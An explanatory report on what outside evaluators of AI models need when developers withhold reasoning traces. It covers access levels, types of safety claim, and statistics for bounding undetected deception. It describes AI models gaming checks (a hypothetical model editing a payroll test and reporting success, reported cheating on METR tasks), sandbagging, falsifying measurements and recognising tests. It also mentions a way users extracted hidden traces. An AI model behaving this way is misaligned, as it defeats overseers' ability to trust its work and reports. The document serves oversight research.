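# What access outside evaluators of AI models need when reasoning traces are withheld

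## Reasoning traces, who withholds them and who evaluates from outside

A reasoning trace, also called a chain of thought, is the text that an AI language model writes before it answers. Models do better on mathematics, programming and long tasks when they can first restate the problem, try an approach, check it and abandon it if it fails. Since 2024, most leading models have come to work this way. The trace is also useful for safety testing because it sometimes contains the model's reason for an action. Developers, the companies that train and control the models, can read it, but outside evaluators, who test a model or check its developer's safety claims without working for that developer, often cannot.

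Suppose an office asks a model to repair a payroll program that fails one of its automatic tests. The model first writes a reasoning trace, which is text for its own use. In it, the model notes that the fault is in a shared library, that its instructions forbid editing the library, and that changing the expected figure in the test would make the failure disappear, probably without anyone noticing. The model then opens two files, alters one line of the test and runs the program again. The log of these steps is the record of its actions. Finally, the model gives its answer, one sentence reporting that every test passes.

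Someone who read only the answer would find nothing wrong. The action record shows the altered test, but an honest mistake would leave the same record. The trace points to intent if it reflects the reasoning behind the behaviour, which it may not. Tests of ability have a similar gap. A model that gets a virology question wrong on purpose, which evaluators call sandbagging, can give the same answer as a model that lacks the knowledge.

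### Four conditions of visibility

Some developers give everyone the raw trace, the text exactly as the model produced it. DeepSeek's guide for programmers, *Thinking Mode*, describes a field that carries the trace next to the answer. Traces are also hard to withhold with open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download and run. *Reasoning Parser*, part of the manual for LightLLM, a program that runs such models, shows DeepSeek-R1 and Alibaba's Qwen3 writing their reasoning between two tags before the final answer, so whoever runs the model can read it.

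Under the second condition, the public gets only a trace summary, which is a shortened or reworded version of the trace. According to *Thinking*, Anthropic's guide to reasoning in its Claude models, a different model writes the summary, and no setting returns the raw text.

A developer can also hide the raw trace from the public but show it to evaluators it chooses. OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) reports that several organisations testing its models before release have read traces directly. The company's reason was that some cases of sandbagging or scheming (a model covertly pursuing its own aims) might be visible only in the traces.

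Some reasoning never becomes text. A model computes its output through layers of internal numbers, called activations, and can work out an answer in them without writing anything down. Newer Claude models choose for each request whether to write a trace, and may write none for simple requests. The developer then has no trace to withhold, and an evaluator who wants to know more has to look inside the model. On Anthropic's service, an evaluator can at least tell whether a trace was hidden or never written, and the difference is worth logging. A hidden trace arrives as a block with an empty text field, while no block arrives if the model skipped the trace.

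### What developers disclosed in late 2026

OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI all withhold the raw trace from ordinary customers. Their terms appear in their developer guides: OpenAI's guide to reasoning models, Anthropic's guide, Google's *Gemini thinking* and SpaceXSI's *Reasoning* (SpaceXSI is xAI's name in its current documentation). The evidence for Alibaba's and OpenAI's open-weight models is more indirect. It comes from LightLLM's manual and a user's remark in *Purpose of response.reasoning_text*, a thread on OpenAI's developer forum, though both are consistent with how open-weight models generally work.

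| Developer and models | What a customer can read | Default | Raw trace? |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, hosted models up to GPT-6.2 | A summary; some organisations must first verify their identity | No summary unless the customer asks | No |
| Anthropic, Claude 5 and later | A summary by another model | Empty text field | No |
| Google, Gemini 2.5 and 3 series | A summary | Answer only | No |
| SpaceXSI (xAI), grok-4.7 | A summary | Encrypted trace with every response in the main programming interface | No |
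| DeepSeek, V4 Pro | The trace, in its own field | Trace returned in thinking mode | Yes |
| Alibaba, Qwen3 (open-weight), per LightLLM | The trace, inside the output | Depends on whether the operator turns reasoning on | Yes |
| OpenAI, gpt-oss (open-weight), per *Purpose of response.reasoning_text* | The full reasoning text | Set by whoever runs the model | Yes |

Access to reasoning traces has narrowed among closed developers. The *xAI Grok 3 mini beta model card* from Box, which resells access to models, lists that April 2025 model's raw traces as accessible, whereas grok-4.7 offers summaries. Anthropic returned summaries by default up to Claude Opus 4.6, with the first lines more detailed than the rest. Its later models return no readable reasoning unless the customer requests it.

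Product wording can mislead on this point. In the introduction to its guide *Thinking*, Google Cloud says Agent Studio users can view the "full thinking process", but the panel described later in the guide contains summaries. An evaluator offered "full reasoning" should ask whether that means the raw trace.

All four closed developers also give customers an encrypted copy of the reasoning, or can do so, because the model needs its earlier reasoning when a conversation continues. The customer sends the copy back and the developer's servers decrypt it. So an outside tester may well have the complete trace on disk, in a form that only the developer can read. OpenAI also reports how many tokens (word fragments) the hidden reasoning took up, from a few hundred to tens of thousands, but this count reveals nothing about the contents. Testers can't rely on asking the model to repeat its reasoning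 in the answer either, since several Claude models may refuse such requests. Anthropic labels those refusals "reasoning_extraction".

These are the terms for ordinary accounts. A private agreement can depart from them, as OpenAI's arrangements with its testers did.

### Why developers withhold traces

Developers now most often say that they withhold traces to prevent copying. Distillation means training one model on the outputs of another, and a trace is more useful for this than an answer because it contains steps the second model can learn to imitate. Anthropic's *Preserved thinking* describes distillation on an industrial scale through thousands of fake accounts. Alongside the commercial argument, Anthropic makes a safety argument that a model trained on such material can gain capabilities without the safeguards Anthropic built against cyberattacks and weapons development.

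Encryption did not fully solve the problem, because a user could edit the conversation before an encrypted trace and get Claude to decrypt and print the trace. Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2 therefore return an error if anything before the trace has changed, unless the customer agrees to continue without it. Starting with GPT-6.2, OpenAI likewise removes reasoning that follows an edited passage, and counts this among its safeguards against distillation. These rules also affect honest testers, because rewriting an earlier turn to see how the model's behaviour changes is an ordinary experimental technique. Without its earlier reasoning, the model may behave differently from the one they meant to test.

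Not every developer has worried about copying. In its documentation for an earlier reasoning model, DeepSeek invited users to "view, display, and distill" the model's traces. Specific suspicions of distillation can also be hard to prove. *Claude Debuts Another Opus*, an August 2026 article from DeepLearning.AI, reports that Braden Hancock, a researcher at the Laude Institute, thinks the few weeks since the launch of Claude Fable 5 were too short for anyone to collect its outputs, train a model on them and release it.

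Even if the copying argument is entirely right, it applies mainly to anonymous mass access. An evaluation under contract produces a limited number of traces, on questions the evaluator chose, and the developer knows who holds them. The traces could still leak, but that risk is a matter for the contract's security terms.

Developers also worry about what traces contain. Anthropic says one purpose of its summaries is "preventing misuse", but doesn't specify which misuse. It also says that traces can include private information, so on some recent models only the account that created a trace, or a linked account, can reuse it. When OpenAI announced its first reasoning model, o1, in *Learning to Reason with LLMs* (September 2024), it said it did not want users to see an "unaligned" trace, meaning one it had not trained to follow its policies.

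OpenAI left the traces untrained because it hoped to monitor them for signs of misconduct, which works only if the model writes freely. If every customer could read the traces, the company would have a strong incentive to train them to look good, and a model trained that way might continue its misconduct but stop writing about it. The announcement also cited user experience and competitive advantage, so safety was not the only reason for withholding the traces.

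Neither concern is a strong reason to stop an evaluator from reading traces in private. Testers of biological and cyber risk already receive OpenAI models without safety mitigations, and the traces of those models are unlikely to be more hazardous than their answers. Private reading does add pressure on the trace if the developer trains the model until the passages an evaluator flagged disappear, but restricting what the developer does with the findings is a better response than preventing the reading.

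### Who the outside evaluators are

Outside evaluators include government institutes, non-profits and commercial firms. The best-known government institutes are the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI) and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), which have both tested models and safeguards from OpenAI and Anthropic. Among the non-profits, METR measures how long a task a model can complete on its own, and SecureBio tests models' practical knowledge of virology. Commercial firms include Irregular, which assesses offensive cybersecurity. OpenAI offers compensation to all its assessors and some decline it, so payment does not separate the groups as clearly as their labels suggest.

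These evaluators do different kinds of work, and their need for the trace varies. OpenAI distinguishes three kinds. In an independent evaluation, the outside team runs its own tests and reaches its own conclusion, for example about whether a model schemes. Withholding the trace can hide what the team is looking for.

In a methodology review, outside evaluators examine the developer's tests instead of running their own. OpenAI chose this approach for gpt-oss, when it tested whether a malicious user could retrain the open-weight model to a high level of biological or cyber capability. Few organizations outside the large labs could have run that experiment, so reviewers spent several weeks reading the methods and results and recommending changes, some of which OpenAI adopted. Reviewers in this role depend on whatever records the developer supplies, including reasoning traces.

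In expert probing, specialists try realistic tasks and score how much the model helped. For ChatGPT Agent and GPT-5, biologists judged how close the model would bring a novice to competent work. They used a reduced-safeguard model, a version with some or all of its refusal training or filters removed. They could do much of this without reasoning traces because they were judging how useful the answers were, except where the model might have been giving less help than it could.

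### Black-box, grey-box and white-box access

Evaluators and developers commonly describe access to a model by the colour of a box. Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026), in *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations*, give the terms fairly exact contents:

- **Black-box access** lets the evaluator send inputs and read outputs, with no view of the model's internals.
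- **Grey-box access** adds a limited view of the internals, such as some activations or the probability that the model gave to each token it wrote. It also allows fine-tuning, which is further training, on the evaluator's own data.
- **White-box access** gives full access to activations and to gradients, the figures that show how a small change inside the model would alter its output. The evaluator can change internal states, and can fine-tune with a loss function (the measure of error that training reduces) of their own design.

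Charnock and colleagues include the raw trace in black-box access, along with reduced-safeguard models and the ability to switch safety filters on and off. This makes some sense, since the trace is text that the model produces, even if the developer intercepts it. But it means that one evaluator with "black-box access" can read every trace while another reads none. An agreement that uses the term without mentioning traces therefore leaves it unclear whether the evaluator will see them.

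The same authors combine model access with information and time into three access levels, each of which includes the one before.

| Level | Access to the model | Information | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| AL1 | Black-box, with raw traces, reduced-safeguard versions, versions from different points in training, and control of filters | System prompt (the developer's standing instructions), list of safeguards and their measured performance, brief statements about internal tests | At least 20 business days |
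| AL2 | Adds fine-tuning on custom data, token probabilities, control of sampling and the responses of safety filters | Adds detailed methods of internal tests and the settings used when the model runs | At least 20 business days |
| AL3 | Adds full activations and gradients, fine-tuning with a custom loss function and direct access to filters | Adds full internal reports and transcripts, and a breakdown of training data | More than 20 business days |

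On this scale, an evaluation with a withheld trace falls short of AL1, the lowest level. Greater depth in other areas does not simply make up for the missing trace, because Charnock and colleagues think model access, information and time largely cannot replace one another. They do allow some limited substitution. For instance, when time is short, token probabilities let an evaluator reach a statistically firm result from fewer runs.

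The labels also don't match exactly. Activations are listed among the grey-box methods, but the AL2 package omits them and only AL3 adds them. An evaluator who wants to examine activations for signs of sandbagging should therefore request them explicitly.

Charnock and colleagues based the levels on public accounts of past evaluations and acknowledge that private practice may differ. As of January 2026, they knew of no outside evaluator that had tried white-box methods on a closed model. They judged AL2 clearly feasible for developers. In practice, evaluators can get much less time than even AL1 provides. UK AISI and Apollo Research, which specialises in testing for scheming, had less than a week with Claude Sonnet 4.5.

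## Stating the safety claim and what would refute it

How much access an evaluation needs depends on the claim it tests. A tester can find out whether a model can write a working attack on a known software flaw by running the code. Finding out whether the model hides its mistakes from users requires telling lies from errors, and the model's answers alone are rarely enough for that. So it makes sense to first write down the claim in a form that evidence could refute, and then ask who has that evidence.

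Evaluators often skip this step. Transformer's *Are AI scheming evaluations broken?* reports that researchers, including some at UK AISI and Oxford, reviewed 445 AI evaluations and found that papers "frequently fail to define concepts" and claim more than their evidence supports.

### Five kinds of claim

| Kind of claim | Example | What would refute it | Where that observation lies |
|---|---|---|---|
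| Inability | The model cannot break into a defended company network | One credible run in which it succeeds | Output and action record |
| Tendency | The model does not tend to deceive users | Deception more often than the claim allows | Output and action record for the falsehood; trace or internals for the intent |
| Detection | A monitor would flag deceptive reasoning | Known cases that the monitor misses | Trace and the monitor's alerts; internals if the model never wrote the reasoning down |
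| Incident | An agent deleted files by mistake, and staff noticed within an hour | A log entry, alert or trace that contradicts the account | Company records, including the stored trace of that run |
| Procedure | The developer completed its tests before release | A missing, late or altered step | Company records |

A claim that a model can't do something is easy to refute but hard to support, because failed runs count as evidence only if the model tried and had a fair chance. One such claim is that a model can't scheme. In *Evaluating Frontier Models for Stealth and Situational Awareness*, Phuong, Zimmermann and colleagues test two reasoning abilities that they think scheming requires. Passing the tests would undercut the claim. Low scores support it, but a model with both abilities could also use them to fail on purpose.

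Claims about tendency need a definition of deception. A model deceives when it leads someone to a false belief because that belief serves some goal. It can do this by lying, leaving out something important or hiding an action. *Can you just train models not to scheme?*, a talk about experiments on two OpenAI models, groups these as "covert actions" and treats them as a measurable stand-in for long-term scheming. According to Apollo Research's *Apollo's GPT-5 evaluations (for OpenAI's system card)*, GPT-5, tested before its release, gave auditors falsified measurements to avoid regulatory violations and broke explicit promises never to use forbidden tools. An evaluator can catch the falsified measurements by comparing the report with the log, but needs the trace to tell whether the model falsified them knowingly, and the trace may not contain the reason.

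One lie refutes the claim "the model never deceives" but not "the model does not tend to deceive". To be refutable, the second claim must specify a rate and a set of conditions. If an evaluator sees no deception in 300 independent runs, and would have recognised every case, the rate under those conditions is below about 1%, with 95% confidence. The rate may be higher under other conditions. UK AISI found that neither Claude Mythos Preview nor Claude Opus 4.7 spontaneously tried to sabotage safety research, but did not conclude that models never will, partly because every model it tested could tell the test scenarios from real use when asked. Measurements of tendency can also reflect capability, and Apollo Research says the two are hard to separate in its own scheming tests.

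A claim that misbehaviour would be detected concerns the monitor as well as the model. Korbak, Balesni and colleagues (2025) acknowledge in *Chain of Thought Monitorability* that monitoring traces misses some misbehaviour, so the claim has to state a detection rate. In *Towards embedded evaluations for AI monitoring*, monika_j and Hobbhahn (2026) divide the claim into parts, the first three of which are that monitors cover every internal use of the model, that they would catch a rogue agent, and that they can themselves be trusted. These parts need different evidence. A list of deployments can refute the first, while the second requires test cases in which the evaluator already knows what the agent did.

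A monitor that reads traces can't flag reasoning the model never writes down. Apollo Research makes this point about models that recognise a test without mentioning it, and therefore asks for access to internals. Anthropic has examined internals itself. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) reports that in 43% of audit transcripts for Claude Mythos 5.2, readings of the internals linked awareness of a test to a concrete choice.

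An account of an incident usually contains several claims. In the payroll example, suppose the developer reports that the model altered the test by mistake and that a monitor flagged the edit within an hour. An evaluator can use the action log to refute the description of the edit, the alert record to refute the timing, and the reasoning trace to refute "by mistake". Running the model again would produce a new trace, so the evaluator needs the stored one. Tests of the finished product are not a substitute either. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that such tests could not have caught the Hugging Face incident, one of several cases of rogue AI agents in 2026, because it arose much earlier in development.

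Claims about procedure rest almost entirely on company records, such as dated approvals, test logs and changes to settings. These claims matter because, as Apollo Research points out, risk also depends on factors such as whether monitors cover all deployments and how staff respond to a warning. The trace is usually irrelevant to these claims unless the procedure is about traces. For example, a developer that promised not to train traces to look harmless could break that promise without leaving an obvious sign in any single trace. The evidence would be in the training settings.

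### Two runs with the same wrong answer

A model that sandbags fails a test on purpose. OpenAI's *A shared playbook for trustworthy third party evaluations* (2026) adds that the model does so because doing well would conflict with some objective. Sandbagging is a particular problem for claims that a model can't do something, because deliberate failures can look like evidence that it can't.

Suppose an evaluator asks a virology question with four options, and the correct answer is B. In the first run, the model doesn't know the answer, compares the options, misremembers a protein and picks C. In the second, it recognises that B is correct but picks C because it has read a note saying that developers will remove virology knowledge from any model that scores above 50%. Both runs output only the letter C and use no tools, so their action records match too. The traces might differ, with only the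 second identifying B as correct and mentioning the 50% threshold. If the developer withholds the traces, the evaluator can't tell the two runs apart from their outputs or action records.

In terms of probability, an answer shifts the odds between choice and inability only by the ratio

P(answer | choice) / P(answer | inability).

If the ratio is 1, the answer tells the evaluator nothing about which explanation is right.

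A longer test can expose a clumsy sandbagger. A model that guesses on 40 such questions should get about ten right. A sandbagger that avoids every correct answer gets none right, which would happen by guessing only about once in 100,000 tests. A more careful model could get ten right on purpose, or fail only the hardest questions, and its score would look like that of a model that didn't know the answers it missed.

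Evaluators can also use outputs alone to test whether a model's score changes when its incentives change. Apollo Research did this with GPT-5.5, in a setting where the model understood that high scores might trigger unlearning (training that removes a capability) or block its release. The model still scored 100% on both versions of one question set and 99.6% on another task, which is reassuring if only the outputs are considered. But Apollo could also read the reasoning traces, and it found moderate or stronger signs that the model suspected an alignment test in 52% of these runs, compared with 0% of the comparison runs. The model may have answered honestly because it would do so anyway, or because it thought someone was checking. OpenAI presents the case as a reason to be cautious about the good score.

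Some writers also use "sandbagging" for a model's behavior in ordinary work, outside tests. *Benevolent Schemers and Where to Find Them* (N8 Programs, 2026), for example, describes OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra as sandbagging safety research. Comparing a model's scores on safety research and on other work could reveal a gap, but it wouldn't show which failures were deliberate, or why.

An evaluator without traces can sometimes refute the claim "the model does not sandbag", but will struggle to support it. Reading the traces would help but would not settle the question, because a model can sandbag without writing in its trace that it is doing so.

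### Four claims about scheming

*Towards evaluations-based safety cases for AI scheming* (Balesni, Hobbhahn and colleagues, 2024) sketches how a developer could argue that its model is unlikely to cause a catastrophe by scheming. The developer could argue that the model cannot scheme, that it could not do serious harm by scheming, or that control measures would prevent the harm. Evidence that the model shares its developer's aims could support any of these arguments.

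Apollo Research has since extended the question to the whole of development. Apollo Research's *Towards embedded evaluations for scheming propensities* (2026) concentrates on "subversion", meaning attempts by a model to undermine the mechanisms that align or control it or its successors. In Apollo's view, a developer can safely continue only if it can confidently claim that:

1. training did not reward subversion;
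2. strong evaluations and red teaming (deliberate attempts to provoke bad behaviour) suggest that the model has no tendency towards it;
3. the model never attempted it during internal use;
4. someone or something would detect subversive reasoning.

Conventional outside testing can directly address only the second claim. The evidence on the first is in training records. Apollo Research proposes "training-run assessments" that examine intermediate versions of the model, its recorded attempts at training tasks, the reward signals and the data. A reasoning model's recorded attempts can include its traces, so a developer that removes the traces shares only part of the training record. The third claim would be refuted by a single attempt of the kind it rules out, anywhere in the company. An evaluator who sees a sample of the logs can therefore refute it but can't confirm it.

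The fourth claim deals with traces most directly, and Apollo says it is why models' reasoning must remain legible. The wording leaves open whether outsiders should read the raw trace or only check the developer's monitor. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026), which announces a project in which six of its staff will spend four months inside OpenAI testing these areas, uses slightly different wording and asks whether relevant reasoning would be "detectable". Reasoning in a readable trace is detectable even if no monitor examines the trace, but it would go undetected. An agreement should specify whether the evaluator is checking that relevant reasoning could be detected or that it would be.

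### Claims about ability and safeguards

OpenAI's playbook matches three other claims to test set-ups. Much of the playbook concerns the harness, the software around a model that gives it prompts, tools and memory and lets it retry failed steps. The table below is a shortened version of OpenAI's.

| Claim | Set-up | Evidence to report |
|---|---|---|
| A system can do a type of task when testers draw out its best performance | The strongest credible harness, tools and budget that a capable user would choose | Harness, tools, budget, cost and time, and why the set-up suits the claim |
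| System A outperforms system B | The same tasks, scoring and budget, with a shared harness or a fixed set of them | Tasks, tools, scoring, harness, cost and known limitations |
| Safeguards are sufficient against a given behaviour or attack | The strongest credible attack by the assumed adversary | Behaviour and safeguards tested, attack strategy, harness and budget |

The first row is about what a system can do, but a safety claim is usually about what it can't do. That is harder to show, because a system may fail a test only because the set-up was weak. When UK AISI raised the budget in a test of cyberattack skills from 10 million to 100 million tokens, performance improved by up to 59% and was still rising at the top of the range. OpenAI recommends reporting such a score as a lower bound. A model's failure with 10 million tokens would be weak evidence that it lacks the skill.

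Scores can also be too high. METR first estimated that GPT-5.4 could handle tasks that take a person roughly 13 hours. Human reviewers then found that some successes came from exploiting flaws in the tests, and excluding those successes lowered the estimate to about 6 hours.

Outside evaluators can refute the claim in the safeguards row using outputs alone. UK AISI's experts found a single attack pattern that got GPT-5.5 to produce prohibited cyber content on all the malicious queries OpenAI had supplied, and they built a harness to reuse it. That content was enough to refute the claim that the safeguards would hold, regardless of the model's reasoning.

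Reasoning traces don't appear in OpenAI's table. Elsewhere in the playbook, OpenAI says the evaluators METR and Apollo have had access to its traces since GPT-5. The company leaves how to test claims about tendency for later work. But a negative finding under the first row depends on ruling out sandbagging, so anyone who uses the table as a checklist should add traces to its evidence column.

### What an outside check can establish

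The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body for AI developers, sorts outside assessments by function. Confirmation means checking the developer's own work by repeating tests, reviewing methods or examining the reasoning from results to conclusions. Robustness means testing the same safety claims with different methods, including attacks on safeguards. Supplementation means adding expertise or staff that the developer lacks.

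The Forum's report doesn't mention reasoning traces, and the omission matters most for confirmation. If the developer concluded from traces that its model was not sandbagging, a reviewer who sees only the write-up can check whether the argument is coherent, but not whether the traces support it. The same problem could arise in the six-week review that Transluce, a research organisation, has agreed to do at OpenAI. According to Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*, its staff will examine how well OpenAI's internal evaluations capture deception, manipulation and exploitation of test flaws.

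The Forum also wants assessors to receive only the minimum information necessary. That rule is reasonable once the claim is written down, because assessors need much less information to check "the safeguards hold" than to check "the model does not deceive". Without a stated claim, the developer can choose what counts as the minimum.

*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) grades audits by how much confidence their findings deserve. It defines four AI Assurance Levels, AAL-1 to AAL-4, which are separate from the access levels AL1 to AL3 that Charnock and colleagues defined. AAL-1 is the best of current practice, and the paper recommends it as a baseline for all frontier AI. AAL-2 is the paper's near-term goal for the most advanced developers. At that level, auditors use more non-public information, rely less on the company's statements and examine risks across the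 company more broadly. The paper considers AAL-3 and AAL-4 not yet feasible. At AAL-4, auditors could rule out significant deception by the company.

That is different from deception by a model. An auditor could establish that a company's records were honest and still not know whether its model had deceived the company. The executive summary by Brundage and colleagues lists model internals, training processes, computing resources, governance records and staff interviews among the things auditors should be able to examine. The list doesn't name traces, so an agreement that copies it should add them.

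In all four schemes, the right test or degree of access depends on what someone wants to establish, and scores need interpretation. The schemes divide the subject differently, and an evaluator can combine them. An evaluation of the claim that a model cannot assist a cyberattack might need OpenAI's strongest set-up, serve the Forum's robustness function and reach AAL-1. A reader who knew all three labels still wouldn't know whether anyone outside the company had read a trace.

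### Narrowing the claim when the trace stays closed

*NeurIPS Should Require Reproducibility Standards for Frontier AI Safety Claims* (Vishwarupe, Flechais and colleagues, 2026) proposes a rule for evidence that a developer won't share. The rule is meant for papers at NeurIPS, a machine-learning conference, but it also suits evaluation reports. A claim has full support if the underlying material is public, and strong but qualified support if independent reviewers can examine it in confidence. If even confidential review is impossible, the claim can serve as context, but not as grounds for saying that a model is below a danger threshold or fit for release. The paper's list of required material includes prompts, scoring rules and model versions, but not traces. If the rule is extended to traces, a developer's private reading of them cannot by itself justify releasing a model.

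Evaluators already vary the strength of their conclusions. In *Scheming research*, Apollo Research judged GPT-5.2 "unlikely to be capable of causing catastrophic harm via scheming", which is a claim about ability. For GPT-5.6 Sol, Apollo made a comparison instead, and found no evidence that the model posed substantially higher risk than the older models it was tested against. Apollo declined to give any formal assessment of Claude Opus 4.6. The comparison is reassuring only to the extent that the older models are safe, and the significance of finding no evidence depends on what the evaluator was able to search.

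An evaluator without the trace could therefore replace "the model does not sandbag" with something like: "Across 500 pairs of questions, the model's score did not fall when we told it that high scores would lead to unlearning. We did not see its reasoning traces and cannot rule out that it recognised the test." If the developer wants to add that its own staff read the traces and found nothing, the report can include that statement and attribute it to the developer.

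## Estimating how much deception goes undetected without the trace

An evaluator who sees no deception in 1,000 runs can put an upper limit on how often the model deceives. That limit depends on recall, the share of real cases that the evaluator's method flags. If recall is 95%, a clean result is strong evidence that the model rarely deceives, but if recall is 10%, the model could have deceived someone in 20 or 30 of those runs and the result might still have been clean. How much a withheld trace weakens the evaluation therefore depends on how far recall falls when a monitor (the person or model looking for misconduct) sees only actions and answers.

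### Detection with and without the trace

Bowen Baker and colleagues at OpenAI made an early version of this comparison in 2025 and found that a monitor reading the trace could be far more effective than one reading actions and outputs alone. OpenAI has since turned the comparison into a standard set of tests, described in its 2025 paper *Monitoring Monitorability*. OpenAI reports the results in its system cards, the safety reports it publishes with new models.

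In each test, one model does a task and a second model, the monitor, answers a question about what the first one did. A separate grader supplies the correct answer. OpenAI varies whether the monitor can read only the trace, only the actions and outputs, or everything.

Some tests plant something in the task, such as a hint, and check whether it influenced the model's answer. Others use problems with few possible solutions, such as a mathematics problem that requires a particular theorem, and examine which steps the model took. A third kind concerns a property of the result that the grader can check, such as whether a program cheats its tests.

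OpenAI scores monitors with a measure called g-mean², which in its basic form is

recall × (share of innocent runs that the monitor leaves unflagged).

A monitor that flags everything has perfect recall but scores zero. The measure is sensible for comparing monitors, but an evaluator can't read recall off OpenAI's charts. Because the second factor is at most 1, the basic score is never higher than recall, so an evaluator can use it as a cautious estimate of recall.

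OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) reports that monitors given the model's reasoning trace did substantially better than monitors given only its actions, and that longer traces generally made detection easier. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), published two months later, used a stronger monitor and also found that it did better with the trace. Both results are averages over many tasks, and monitors given only actions can do better on some types of misconduct.

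A highly destructive action is incriminating on its own, and OpenAI thinks monitors that see only actions would flag many kinds of severe misconduct. When OpenAI tested for deliberate sabotage of its own services, monitors that could read actions did significantly better than those that saw only the trace. But OpenAI acknowledges that with sandbagging, it is hard to tell from actions alone whether the model meant to fail.

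A model's trace can also look more honest than its behaviour. In one test with broken tools, GPT-5.6 Sol often acknowledged the failure in its trace and sometimes planned to disclose it, but its final answer could still present unchecked work as complete. A monitor reading only the trace never saw that answer. Evaluators who obtain traces should therefore read them alongside the action record.

Recall also depends on what the monitor is built to detect. OpenAI instructed GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-6 Astra to sandbag on WMDP, a set of multiple-choice questions about dangerous knowledge, and their accuracy fell from 84.8% to 68.9%. A monitor built to find sandbagging, with access only to the trace, flagged nearly all of GPT-5.6 Sol's deliberate errors. The first layer of OpenAI's general misconduct monitor read the full record, including the trace, and flagged almost none. So under an agreement that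 grants "monitoring with access to traces", recall could be close to 100% or close to zero, depending on the monitor.

### What evaluators learned from raw traces

METR's work on GPT-5 shows fairly directly what traces add. According to METR's *Progress Report* (2025), an AI review of the model's reasoning helped METR conclude that GPT-5 was unlikely to be underperforming on purpose. Scores alone could hardly have supported that conclusion. The review also found many cases of cheating.

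Both findings depend on the assumption that training had not taught the model to keep incriminating thoughts out of its trace. METR could not establish that by reading traces, so it asked OpenAI to complete a checklist of assurances. For a later model, GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, METR's key assumptions included OpenAI's statement that training had put no direct pressure on the model to hide misaligned reasoning. Evaluators who have access to traces therefore also need information about how the developer trained the model.

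With GPT-5.6 Sol, undetected cheating would have changed the main result. METR (2026) had access to raw traces and detected a higher rate of cheating than in any other public model it had tested with the same standard set-up. In one task, the model extracted hidden source code that contained the expected answer. METR's estimate of the model's "time horizon", the length of task in human working time that it completes half the time, depended almost entirely on how METR counted the cheating:

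| Treatment of detected cheating | Estimated time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count as failure (METR's standard method) | About 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discard the attempts | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count as success | More than 270 hours | Beyond the range METR considers reliable |

METR did not consider any of these a robust measurement. An evaluator who missed the cheating would unknowingly have produced something like the last row. The evaluation shows how much a result can depend on the share of cheating that evaluators detect. It doesn't show how much of that detection came from the traces, because METR doesn't report how many cases came to light through them, and some of the cheating would probably have been visible in the actions.

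METR found it somewhat reassuring that GPT-5.6 Sol misbehaved so openly, because it suggested that OpenAI would also detect more worrying tendencies. If future models show far fewer faults, METR says it could become more concerned, because those models may have learned to avoid detection. The rate of flagged misconduct is the true rate multiplied by the monitor's recall, so a fall in flags can mean better behaviour or worse detection.

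Other evaluators have had to leave models out of their analyses. UK AISI's *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations* examined whether models reasoned about cheating in their traces during cyber tests, but excluded GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.5 because UK AISI lacked full access to their reasoning. Apollo Research had no access to GPT-5.6 Sol's traces, so it had to use the older GPT-5.5 as the comparison when measuring how often GPT-6 Astra mentioned being tested.

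### From recall to an upper limit

Suppose a model deceives in a proportion *p* of runs and the evaluator's method has recall *r*. A given run then produces a true flag with probability *pr*. If the runs are independent, the probability of no flags in *n* runs is

(1 − *pr*)ⁿ.

The 95% upper limit is the value of *p* at which this probability drops to 5%. For small rates, that happens when *npr* is about 3, because the natural logarithm of 20 is almost exactly 3. So

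upper limit on *p* ≈ 3 / (*n* × *r*).

The earlier example, in which 300 clean runs gave a limit of about 1%, assumes that the evaluator recognises every instance (*r* = 1). The table applies the formula to lower values of recall. These values are illustrations, not measurements of any particular monitor.

| Recall | Upper limit after 1,000 clean runs | Clean runs needed for a limit of 0.1% |
|---|---|---|
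| 1.00 | 0.30% | 3,000 |
| 0.95 | 0.32% | About 3,200 |
| 0.60 | 0.50% | 5,000 |
| 0.10 | 3.0% | 30,000 |

If withholding the trace lowers recall from 95% to 60%, the damage is modest. The evaluator can make up for it with roughly 60% more runs, which may be easier than negotiating for access. A drop to 10% is much more serious, and at zero there is no limit on how much deception could go undetected. Recall without the trace may well be near zero for sandbagging on multiple-choice questions, where the action record is a single letter.

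For some falsehoods, the trace hardly affects recall. Apollo gave GPT-6 Astra a simulated research task in which the model could falsify data labels. Astra falsified labels in 17 of 10,000 ordinary runs, compared with 36 of 100 for GPT-5.6 Sol. In another 20,000 runs, with a prompt that described the harm inaccurate data would cause, Astra falsified nothing. An evaluator can check labels against the data, so recall for false labels should be close to 1, and 20,000 clean runs give an upper limit of about 0.015% on the falsification rate. That limit doesn't apply to other conditions. Apollo gave the low rates little weight, partly because the model so often mentioned that it was being tested.

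When a method does flag cases, the evaluator can use the same reasoning to estimate the true rate of deception instead of a limit on it, by dividing the confirmed rate by recall. If an evaluator confirms deception in 0.5% of runs with a recall of 50%, the best estimate of the true rate is 1%. The evaluator must first remove false alarms, including honest mistakes, and this too can require the trace.

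### Why more runs don't help when recall is unknown

More runs tighten the limit on *p* × *r*, the rate of detectable deception, but they don't determine *p* and *r* separately. After a million clean runs, the product is below about three in a million, but a true deception rate of 3% would still fit the data if the monitor caught only one case in 10,000.

If a model withholds a relevant fact and nothing in the action record shows that it knew the fact, a monitor that sees only the actions will miss the omission in every run. Averaging over more runs won't correct for this type of deception, because averaging only reduces random error.

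The evaluator has to measure recall, which requires a set of real cases, including any that the monitor missed. The set also has to be large enough to establish high recall. If a monitor catches all of *k* known cases, the 95% lower limit on its recall is 0.05 to the power 1/*k*. With two cases the limit is 22%, and with five it is 55%. It takes 59 cases, all caught, to raise the limit to 95%.

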